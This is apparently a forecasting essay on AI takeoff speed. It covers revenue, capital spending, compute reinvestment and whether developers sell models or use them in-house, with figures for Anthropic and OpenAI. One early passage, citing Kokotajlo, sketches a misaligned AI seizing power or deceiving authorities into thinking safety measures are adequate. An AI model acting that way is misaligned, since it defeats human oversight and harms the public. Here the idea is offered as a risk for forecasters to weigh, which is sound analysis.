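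Byrnes answered that people surprised by what the models could do should change their minds for that reason, and that the revenue figure then adds little. He expected language models to level off at a point where they mainly assist skilled people, perhaps with an impact comparable to the internet's. He thought the models lacked the ability to keep forming new concepts and correcting old ones without going astray.

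Byrnes is right that Christiano chose the even spread, and the ratio of 3.5 to 1 depends on that choice. But anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has to expect revenue to stop growing at some level, and can name that level before the figures come in.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a world in which investment in AI had reached trillions of dollars and revenue probably had too. Yudkowsky called that "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. But he also said he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years later, AI were a big deal without being anything like advanced AI, with much better coding tools, for example, or a $100 billion industry in AI companions. Today's revenue is therefore not far outside what he could accept, and most of the evidence against his version of a fast takeoff would come at revenues between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

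### Why danger could come before growth

Even if revenue did point to a gradual takeoff, people might have less time than they would infer from economic figures. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI abilities that will eventually speed up economic growth may not be the ones that could bring about the point of no return, and the two effects would follow after different delays, so he sees no strong reason to expect the two dates to be close together.

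AI might become dangerous before it can replace workers across the economy, partly because of cost. To replace those workers, an AI has to be cheaper than they are, but one that advises a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. Seizing power may also be faster than transforming the economy. Companies need years to design products and build factories, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI might not even need to seize power openly. If it could persuade the authorities that existing safety measures were adequate and that the people asking for more were paranoid, its position would improve with time.

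Kokotajlo also describes a cold war in which governments keep the best AI off the market, so GDP hardly changes.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Yet world output was still on roughly its ancient trend and didn't accelerate strongly until about 1850, so someone watching only GDP would have missed the change in who held power. Kokotajlo warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, since the Europeans were people and not a new technology acting for itself.

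AI could become able to cause a catastrophe before it clearly speeds up economic growth, even though there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe. Kokotajlo argues that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks (an illustrative figure) before growth clearly sped up, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one kind of catastrophe.

AI's growth also shows up late in GDP because AI starts as a small share of output, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI adds $200 billion a year to world output and triples annually, while the other $100 trillion grows 3% a year. Total growth is 3.4% in the first year and 4.1% in the second, which would look like ordinary good years. It reaches 12% in the fourth year and 61% in the sixth. On these figures, a four-year doubling ends just before the first one-year doubling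 begins, so Christiano would call the takeoff slow. If AI grew tenfold each year instead, output would double within one year before any four-year doubling had finished, and the takeoff would count as fast even though AI's growth was equally smooth.

Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger against GDP than against revenue. In one of his own scenarios, weaker AI has highly profitable applications before the point of no return, and everyone is already alarmed by then. He agrees that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better guide than GDP, because investors can react to a new capability before it spreads through the economy.

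### Inferring a boom from investment

Investment gives an even earlier signal than revenue, since companies build data centres before customers use them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates how much more productive AI would have to become to justify what companies are spending.

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. An estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027 would bring the total for 2024 to 2027 to $2.452 trillion. The 2026 forecast equals 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s.

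In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to productivity. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing it. The companies must then have owned $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion of equipment. If productivity is multiplied by m, they want 620m. Over four years they have to replace the first year's wear, buy the extra equipment, and replace the wear on the larger stock for three more years. In billions of dollars:

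2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m]

Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending makes sense only if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive.

On its own, that boom adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The paper assumes a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. If both happen, the gain is 58 points and AI makes up 39% of the economy. For comparison, the paper cites economist Daron Acemoglu's task-by-task estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

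The result depends on the assumption that the companies, taken together, aren't destroying value. The calculation measures the boom that managers expect, and managers can be wrong, as they were when telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, and also that companies may overinvest because each hopes to win a market that only a few can. If half of the $2.452 trillion were wasted, the same equation would give a boom of about 1.6 instead of 2.7.

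Other assumptions matter less. None of the five companies has given formal guidance for 2027, but if spending that year matched 2026, m would still be about 2.4. Calculated separately for each company, m ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the finding of a large expected boom doesn't depend on one firm.

The investment figures depend partly on AI developers' own sales forecasts. The estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending relies partly on computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use, and they based those agreements on the sales they expect. A forecaster who counts Anthropic's revenue targets and Amazon's spending as two pieces of evidence is partly counting one forecast twice.

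In the 2021 debate, Christiano predicted that companies would invest trillions in AI, largely in the hope of future profit, and five companies are now on course to do so within four years. Their spending counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation would keep such investment unattractive, but it provides little evidence about whether progress will be smooth. Wachter and Wachter assume that productivity rises in sudden jumps, so their scenarios can't test whether it does.

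### What revenue can and cannot reveal

AI already earns enough to rule out the most extreme version of a fast takeoff, in which it earns almost nothing until advanced AI arrives. People also pay for AI despite its large weaknesses, as Christiano expected.

Early revenue does not yet show whether AI is in a gradual takeoff or heading for a plateau. Language models could easily earn $200 billion a year on the way to mattering about as much as the internet, even if they then stopped improving. You and Bye argue that if progress stopped after combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic passed $300 billion, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, because customers would keep finding uses for existing models. Even $1 trillion in revenue would therefore be weak evidence of further progress unless the models were also getting better at new kinds of work.

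Extending the revenue trend is weak evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. Starting from $200 billion a year in August 2026, the same growth rate gives early 2031, and tripling each year gives the spring of 2032. AI Futures Project gives this method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. It also isn't clear how much revenue advanced AI would bring in, since competition can push prices down until a very capable model earns little, and internal use doesn't show up in sales.

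Slow revenue growth is a poor reason to feel safe. A developer's revenue might be growing slowly because its models have stopped improving, or because it has found a better use for them in-house. To tell which, a forecaster needs to know what the unreleased models can do and how much of the developer's computing power goes to running them.

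## Following the money into computing power

Revenue affects the pace of AI development mainly by paying for compute. In the reinvestment loop, a developer uses some of its chips to train a better model and others to serve the customers that model attracts, then puts their payments towards more chips for the next model. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the company as growing this way (Friar, 2026).

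Each round of the loop takes a year or more. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so strong sales this year mostly add to the compute it will have next year or the year after.

### A small model of the loop

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how much extra revenue comes from extra compute. Suppose a developer spends C on compute in one year and earns revenue of

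R = kCᵃ,

where k is a constant and a sets how strongly revenue responds to compute. The developer then spends a fixed share s of its revenue on the following year's compute, which is therefore

skCᵃ.

Doubling compute today multiplies next year's compute by 2^a, the second year's by 2^(a²), and the third year's by 2^(a³). If a = 0.8, compute in the third year is 2^0.512, or about 1.4, times what it would otherwise have been. If a = 1.2, it is 2^1.728, or about 3.3, times as high.

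The table assumes that $1 billion of compute brings in $4 billion of revenue, and that the developer spends half its revenue on compute.

| a | After three rounds, starting from $1 billion | After three rounds, starting from $2 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion | 1.4 |
| 1 | $8 billion | $16 billion | 2 |
| 1.2 | $12.5 billion | $41.3 billion | 3.3 |

When a is below 1, growth slows as compute approaches a ceiling of $32 billion in this example, and a head start shrinks. This could happen because a developer serves its most profitable customers first, or because competition pushes prices down. When a is above 1, growth speeds up each round and an early lead widens. This could happen while better models are passing the break-even success rate on many tasks at once, as coding agents seem to have done.

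### Estimating the response from company figures

Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of compute growth gives a rough estimate of a.

| Developer and period | Measure of compute | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue | Estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Electrical capacity | 9.5-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Computing power | 17-fold | 10-fold | 0.8 |
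| Anthropic, first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026 | Spending | 4.3-fold | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | Spending | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.7 |

OpenAI's capacity and revenue figures come from Friar. Electrical capacity understates the growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. Using these figures lowers the estimate of *a* from slightly above 1 to 0.8.

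Anthropic's compute spending rose by 329% over the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, and revenue rose much faster. Tom's Hardware reported that revenue per dollar of compute climbed from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, partly because Anthropic had bought $5 billion worth of compute on expensive short contracts. Asianet Newsable put compute spending for that quarter at $10 billion.

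Better algorithms and products would have raised revenue over these periods even without more compute, so the true value of a is probably lower than the year-on-year estimates. Revenue also pays for compute, so the two rise together whatever the value of a. Friar may be right that more compute would have brought OpenAI customers sooner, but the figures don't show whether a is above or below 1, so a forecaster should work through both cases.

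### Davidson's growth model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models the loop in far more detail. It tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI can automate more cognitive tasks, which Davidson weights by their economic value in 2020. His best guess was that automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%.

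Investment grows at its old pace until AI can automate about 6% of this work. Companies and governments then "wake up" to the value of AI and begin spending much more. Davidson guessed that, after the wake-up, global spending on AI chips would double about every three years. He based this on recent chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in wartime. Each year, developers would also triple the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run. Effective compute in the largest run would therefore grow about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once that share reached its limit.

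In Davidson's model, automation speeds up AI development by raising GDP, which pays for more chips, and by doing some of the research. Going from 20% to 100% automation took about five years in his best-guess scenario, compared with about 12 without these effects. When he varied the assumptions, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

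Investors began spending heavily on AI well before it was earning what the 6% threshold suggests. Davidson assumed that workers receive about half of a $100 trillion world economy, or $50 trillion, so 6% of their work is worth $3 trillion a year. The generative AI market's run-rate of about $200 billion is 0.4% of that $50 trillion. Yet Epoch AI says annual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. Davidson put investment in the tens of billions when he wrote. His threshold refers to work that AI could readily take over within about a year, which is more than the work customers already pay for, so his model may have been less wrong about the timing than these figures imply.

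Spending also grew faster than he expected. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, so it doubles in 16 months instead of three years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

Some of the model's results depend on arbitrary choices. Its code calculates the difficulty of easy tasks from the difficulty of hard ones. If a forecaster assumes that full automation needs 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the code cuts the requirement for 5% automation to about a twelfth. The wake-up then comes about two and a half years sooner, even though harder final tasks are no reason to expect the first ones to be easier.

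The model also leaves out data. A developer might have plenty of money and chips but too few examples of the work it wants to automate. Davidson acknowledged this omission, as well as that of the delay between developing an AI system and putting it to use. The model may also overstate how much automation adds to GDP, because a firm can profit by replacing a worker with an AI that does somewhat less but costs far less. If adding researchers brings smaller returns than Davidson assumed, full automation could come around 2045 instead of 2040.

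For forecasting investment, the model's most serious omission is the possibility of a slump. Its investors keep spending once they recognize AI's potential, but real investors could pay to automate the easy tasks, tire of waiting for the harder ones, and withdraw their money.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI spent their money

Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training. Tom's Hardware worked out the split from the company's share prospectus.

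| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2 on compute for every dollar it earned, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later it spent 55 cents for every dollar earned. The small model's assumption that this share is fixed therefore fits a young company poorly, though it may fit better as growth slows.

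By 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying for its research. The company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, marketing and cloud partners' cut. It spent 36 of those cents on compute for training, research and internal use. The serving cost would have been higher with enough chips to meet demand.

OpenAI still relies heavily on investors. Its research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025 and exceeded its revenue in both years, according to TechSpot. Those figures include salaries, but $10.59 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, which rents it computing power. The direct cost of providing its products was $7.5 billion in 2025. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Jin's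 *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Money earned and money raised

Developers also buy compute with money from investors who expect future sales. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by Zvi. Over its whole history, it had therefore spent less than $10 billion more than it received from customers and other sources.

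In November it raised another $119.5 billion in its share sale, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. The two sums come to about $261 billion, nearly seven times its revenue of about $38 billion from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Much of the investors' money probably serves as a guarantee, because a supplier that builds a data centre for Anthropic needs some assurance that Anthropic can pay the rent in a bad year.

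The amount a developer can raise depends on its share price as well as its sales. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. If M is this multiple, and the developer sells new shares worth a fraction f of the company each year and spends the proceeds on compute, its compute budget becomes

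(s + fM)R.

With s = 0.5, f = 5% and M = 40, the budget is 2.5 times revenue, and investors supply four-fifths of it. If the multiple halves, the budget falls to 1.5 times revenue, a cut of 40%, even though customers pay as much as before. A fall in share prices can therefore slow the loop before sales change, and high share prices can keep a developer with weak sales growing for years.

### How much compute is left to buy

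The leading developers have been able to expand faster than chip production because they started with a modest share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Even the five best-equipped developers combined probably used less than half. Other companies used the rest for smaller language models, image generators, biology, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

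A developer with strong revenue can outbid these other users, and sometimes its competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to the rival developer xAI, and part of a second one.

Leading developers can outbid others for chips only until they have most of them. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year, while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. For it to keep quadrupling, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of current world output.

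Davidson's model has the same two phases: growth is fast while the leaders take a larger share of the chips, then slows. However, he counts only the share used in the largest training run. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when growth slows. Even constant spending adds new chips each year, the chips improve, and developers can keep training new models with the compute they have.

Electricity and building sites may limit growth sooner. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expected to have over 10 gigawatts in 2027. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Investors have also begun to worry that political opposition will stop companies from building data centres. Chip supply also depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. A war there would interrupt the loop between revenue and computing power, however much developers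 were earning.

When supply is short, some of the extra spending on compute only raises prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. A developer that doubled its budget while rents rose 30% would get only 54% more compute. A forecaster who converts revenue into compute at last year's prices will therefore overestimate how much compute developers can buy.

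### Commitments made in advance

Tom's Hardware listed the largest deals for future compute in Anthropic's first filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | No, except after a default |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
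| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure a site in time |

Including some less definite purchases from Google, AMD and others, the total was roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic's amended filing listed commitments of $895.4 billion, excluding those purchases. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months of September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

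Anthropic can afford the first year of its compute commitments. At its third-quarter rate, it would bring in about $68 billion in revenue over a year, and it had $132 billion in reserve before the November share sale. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps spending 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it will need about $210 billion in annual revenue to pay for them, slightly more than its revenue target for 2028.

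Anthropic could miss that target and still survive for several years. If revenue never rose above its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030, and it could add about $251 billion from its reserves and the share sale. It would owe $447.5 billion for compute and, at the third quarter's rate, perhaps $95 billion for everything else. It would therefore run out of money around the end of 2030. By then it would have bought no compute beyond its existing commitments, so those commitments threaten its later growth well before its survival.

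OpenAI is more exposed. It has signed up for about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, with lower revenue and much larger losses, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Spread over the four years to the end of 2030, that is more than $180 billion a year, compared with a revenue run-rate of $50 billion. Friar says OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible, so it may be able to postpone or avoid some of the spending. For forecasting, the amount it could avoid matters more than the total.

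### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, investors became less willing to pay for expected growth. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that by November 20 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 10% below its recent high and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had lost all its gains for the year. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 during this decline. They rose on the first day, dropped sharply on the second and for a time traded below $83, but by December 3 they were 45% above that price.

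The next day, chip shares fell again after news that OpenAI's sales were behind target. The main index of chip companies lost 6.4%, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). It was still roughly a third higher than at the start of the year, judging from the closing prices in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

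Share prices are also a noisy measure of confidence in AI. The Business Times' *Nasdaq slides as Nvidia, OpenAI fuel fresh AI jitters on Wall Street* attributes much of the December 4 fall to a report that Nvidia would delay its quarterly accounts, a day after members of Congress questioned its chief executive about his private life. Investors were also worried about expected interest-rate rises. Higher rates reduce what they will pay today for profits many years away, even if they still expect those profits.

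The fall has made it harder for developers to raise money, but they can still do it. Many AI companies have postponed selling shares to the public until 2027, The Korea Times reports. OpenAI had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. In China, shares in the developer Z.AI have lost more than 85% since June. Yet The Straits Times reports that in October another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan, up from the 50 billion it originally sought.

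### How a revenue shortfall would spread

OpenAI's annualized revenue run-rate was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. That implies a target of about $62 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. The Hindustan Times attributes much of the slowdown to a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

The missing revenue adds to OpenAI's losses because the company owes much of the rent on its chips whether or not customers use them. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, enough to cover losses at the third quarter's rate for about three years. But investors may also react to the shortfall. OpenAI cut its fundraising target by at least $10 billion, though the wider fall in AI shares may explain some of that cut. That amount is nearly a full year of the missing revenue, and it is a fifth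 of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

If OpenAI then delays or cancels orders, its suppliers lose income they were counting on. Oracle and Nvidia depend on it as a major customer. Smaller companies that rent out chips, often bought with borrowed money, have less room for error because their loan payments continue when a customer leaves. Shares in three of them, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell sharply on December 4.

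Lenders might respond by charging every data-centre builder more, including those whose customers are doing well. Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it could lose some of its contracted capacity if its partners cannot raise the money to buy chips. A disappointing year at OpenAI could therefore leave Anthropic with less compute, even if Anthropic met its own sales targets.

At first, however, a competitor might gain. The owners of chips that OpenAI no longer wanted would have to rent them to someone else, probably for less. Anthropic got Colossus 1 because the data centre's owner had more compute than it chose to keep. Rivals would lose out later, because suppliers would have built fewer new data centres.

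In the small model, if a shortfall cuts a developer's compute by 20%, then three rounds later its compute is 11% below what it would otherwise have been with a = 0.8, and 32% below with a = 1.2. The effect on research would be delayed, because developers have already booked most of their compute for the next year or so, and chips that customers leave idle can run experiments as long as the developer can pay for them. A forecaster who sees sales fall short at the end of 2026 should therefore lower the compute forecast for 2028 more than the one for 2027.

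## Deciding whether to sell a model or use it in-house

A developer can use its chips to serve customers or to speed up its own research, and coding agents have made the second use more valuable. Coding has earned developers more than any other capability, and much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed. Better coding therefore makes a model both easier to sell and more useful in-house.

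Selling a model takes up chips the developer could use to run it in-house, and it also helps rivals. A developer worried about rivals can withhold the model completely, while one that only needs more chips can raise its prices or limit how much customers use the model.

### What the next batch of chips would earn

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show roughly what a developer gives up by keeping chips for research. The company took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on the compute that served paying customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in $6.84. About $5.50 of that was left after marketing and the cloud partners' cut. If customers were waiting, as they were that spring, moving $100 million of compute from research to sales would have brought in about $550 million after those expenses. The gain would have been much smaller if Anthropic had needed to cut prices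 to sell the extra capacity, because selling 10% more work at prices 5% lower raises revenue by only 4.5%.

If the next model will add $10 billion a year in revenue and the developer keeps 66 cents of each dollar, as Anthropic did, finishing the model a week sooner is worth about $127 million. The $100 million of chips should then stay in research only if they help finish the model more than about four weeks sooner.

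Suppose a developer could use some of its chips either to serve customers, earning $550 million, or to speed up its own research by three weeks, worth about $380 million. It does better to sell. If a better coding model then makes research 50% more productive, the same chips save four and a half weeks, worth about $570 million, so the developer does better to keep them. But if customers would also pay 10% more for the better model, selling would bring in $605 million and would again be the better choice. A better model makes chips more valuable in both uses, so it doesn't automatically push a developer towards keeping them. The example leaves out any benefit to later models, which favours research, and the risk that the research fails, which favours sales.

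Some research also needs chips in very large blocks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that making GPT-5 as large as the earlier trend implied would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments, and it used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than its predecessor.

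The same comparison applies to each researcher's use of AI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. OpenAI gave up roughly that much revenue if paying customers wanted the chips, but if the chips were spare, it spent only what they cost to run, perhaps $350 if serving costs are the same share of revenue as at Anthropic. To be worth it, the agents would have to raise the output of a researcher who costs $4,000 a day by 60% if customers wanted the chips, but by only 9% if the chips were spare.

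OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. A year's use at the list price of $2,400 a day costs about $880,000, so 30% of a team's compute is worth more than that if the team has over $2.9 million of compute per researcher. OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft in 2025 would have covered that much compute for about 3,600 people. However, the question was hypothetical, and no one had to give up any compute.

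Each extra dollar a developer spends on agents also brings a smaller gain. METR (2026) measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors implied that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, to cut the training time by 1%. METR ran six agents on the problem and estimated the budget at which a person would have achieved as much, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The agent is the better buy only for budgets below this horizon.

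The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from two older models disappeared when METR measured them again. METR suggests that agents can find only some kinds of improvement and soon run out of them, which would explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. On this evidence, a developer with those agents had little reason to take many chips from customers for unattended research. Newer models may do better, and METR did not test people and agents working together.

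### Whether the best models are worth more in-house

Davidson suggested in his 2023 report that developers might keep their best models for their own research, giving up some sales now in return for a longer lead.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the case for selling. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Adding publicly funded research brings the contribution to about 0.4 points, a fifth of the total. The rest came from sources such as more equipment, better management and learning on the job. Epoch AI estimates that 10% more labour would raise output by about 6%, roughly five times as much as 10% more R&D. Companies also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so there is far more to gain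 from automating ordinary work than from automating research.

These figures may understate the value of research, because its benefits are hard to trace. Epoch AI allows for this by crediting research with all productivity growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. Even then, raising research spending by a given percentage increases output only half as much as raising labour by the same percentage.

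Epoch AI adds that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it. This is less true of AI developers than of most firms. A developer that finds a better training method can use it in every model it sells and keep it secret for a while. So Epoch AI's argument is much stronger as a forecast of where AI's total value will come from than as advice on what to do with one new model.

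Epoch AI also expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research, because researchers do much more than reason. It judged that only six of the 14 tasks it listed for medical scientists needed abstract reasoning alone. Events since then partly support this prediction. Revenue has come from selling AI widely, as Epoch AI predicted, but coding, a large part of AI research, has earned far more than general office work. AI has also proved famous theorems, while office workers who don't program still use it little.

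The most important disagreement for a developer is whether smarter AI can speed up research without more chips for experiments. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, each input becomes a bottleneck when the other grows. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, but cites 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. If research effort and experimental compute count equally and are both 1 at the start, an elasticity of 0.7 gives

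speed of progress = [½E^(−3/7) + ½C^(−3/7)]^(−7/3),

where E is research effort and C is compute. The table shows what happens when only the effort grows.

| Research effort | Speed of progress with the same compute |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4 times as fast |
| 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times |

On these assumptions, a developer that kept its best model in-house would soon need sales or investors to pay for more chips. With an elasticity of 1 or more, there would be no ceiling, and keeping the model in-house would look much better. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, the former Epoch researcher Tamay Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because many other changes had to happen alongside the extra power.

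Developers can both use a model in-house and sell it. They can keep a new model in-house for a few months before selling it, and they can reserve most of their chips for research while selling to as many customers as the rest can serve. Anthropic's spending already resembles this split. In the first half of 2026, it spent about two and a half times as much on compute for training, research and internal use as on serving paying customers.

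When a developer restricts work on one model, it can readily use the chips for other research. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The September report *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Chips allocated to similar work on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. A regulator who limits internal use of one model should therefore not expect the chips to go to customers.

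### How much of the research AI does

Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work, by the company's own measure. Claude also did most of the rating, so it may have been judging its own work. If people no longer had to spend any time on that 26%, they could do about 1.35 times as much work in total (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because Claude may still need help with the work it leads, or larger, because it also assists with the rest. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Any bias in the ratings would also affect that forecast.

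OpenAI more narrowly measures how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In the September report, an AI classifier reviewed records of agents' work, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It left out cases with unclear outcomes. By November, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

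Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. If a team stops giving agents tasks they are likely to fail, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same.

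People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

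In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that forecasters exaggerate what AI can do alone. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 times higher than his OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than his Google figure, partly because benchmark tasks are tidier and partly because the benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers. An expert who knows the project might work up to ten times faster.

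Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will do research without people, but they are weaker evidence of how much AI helps people who supervise it. An agent that fails often can still save time if the researcher notices quickly. In a small OpenAI survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

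### Whether research has become faster

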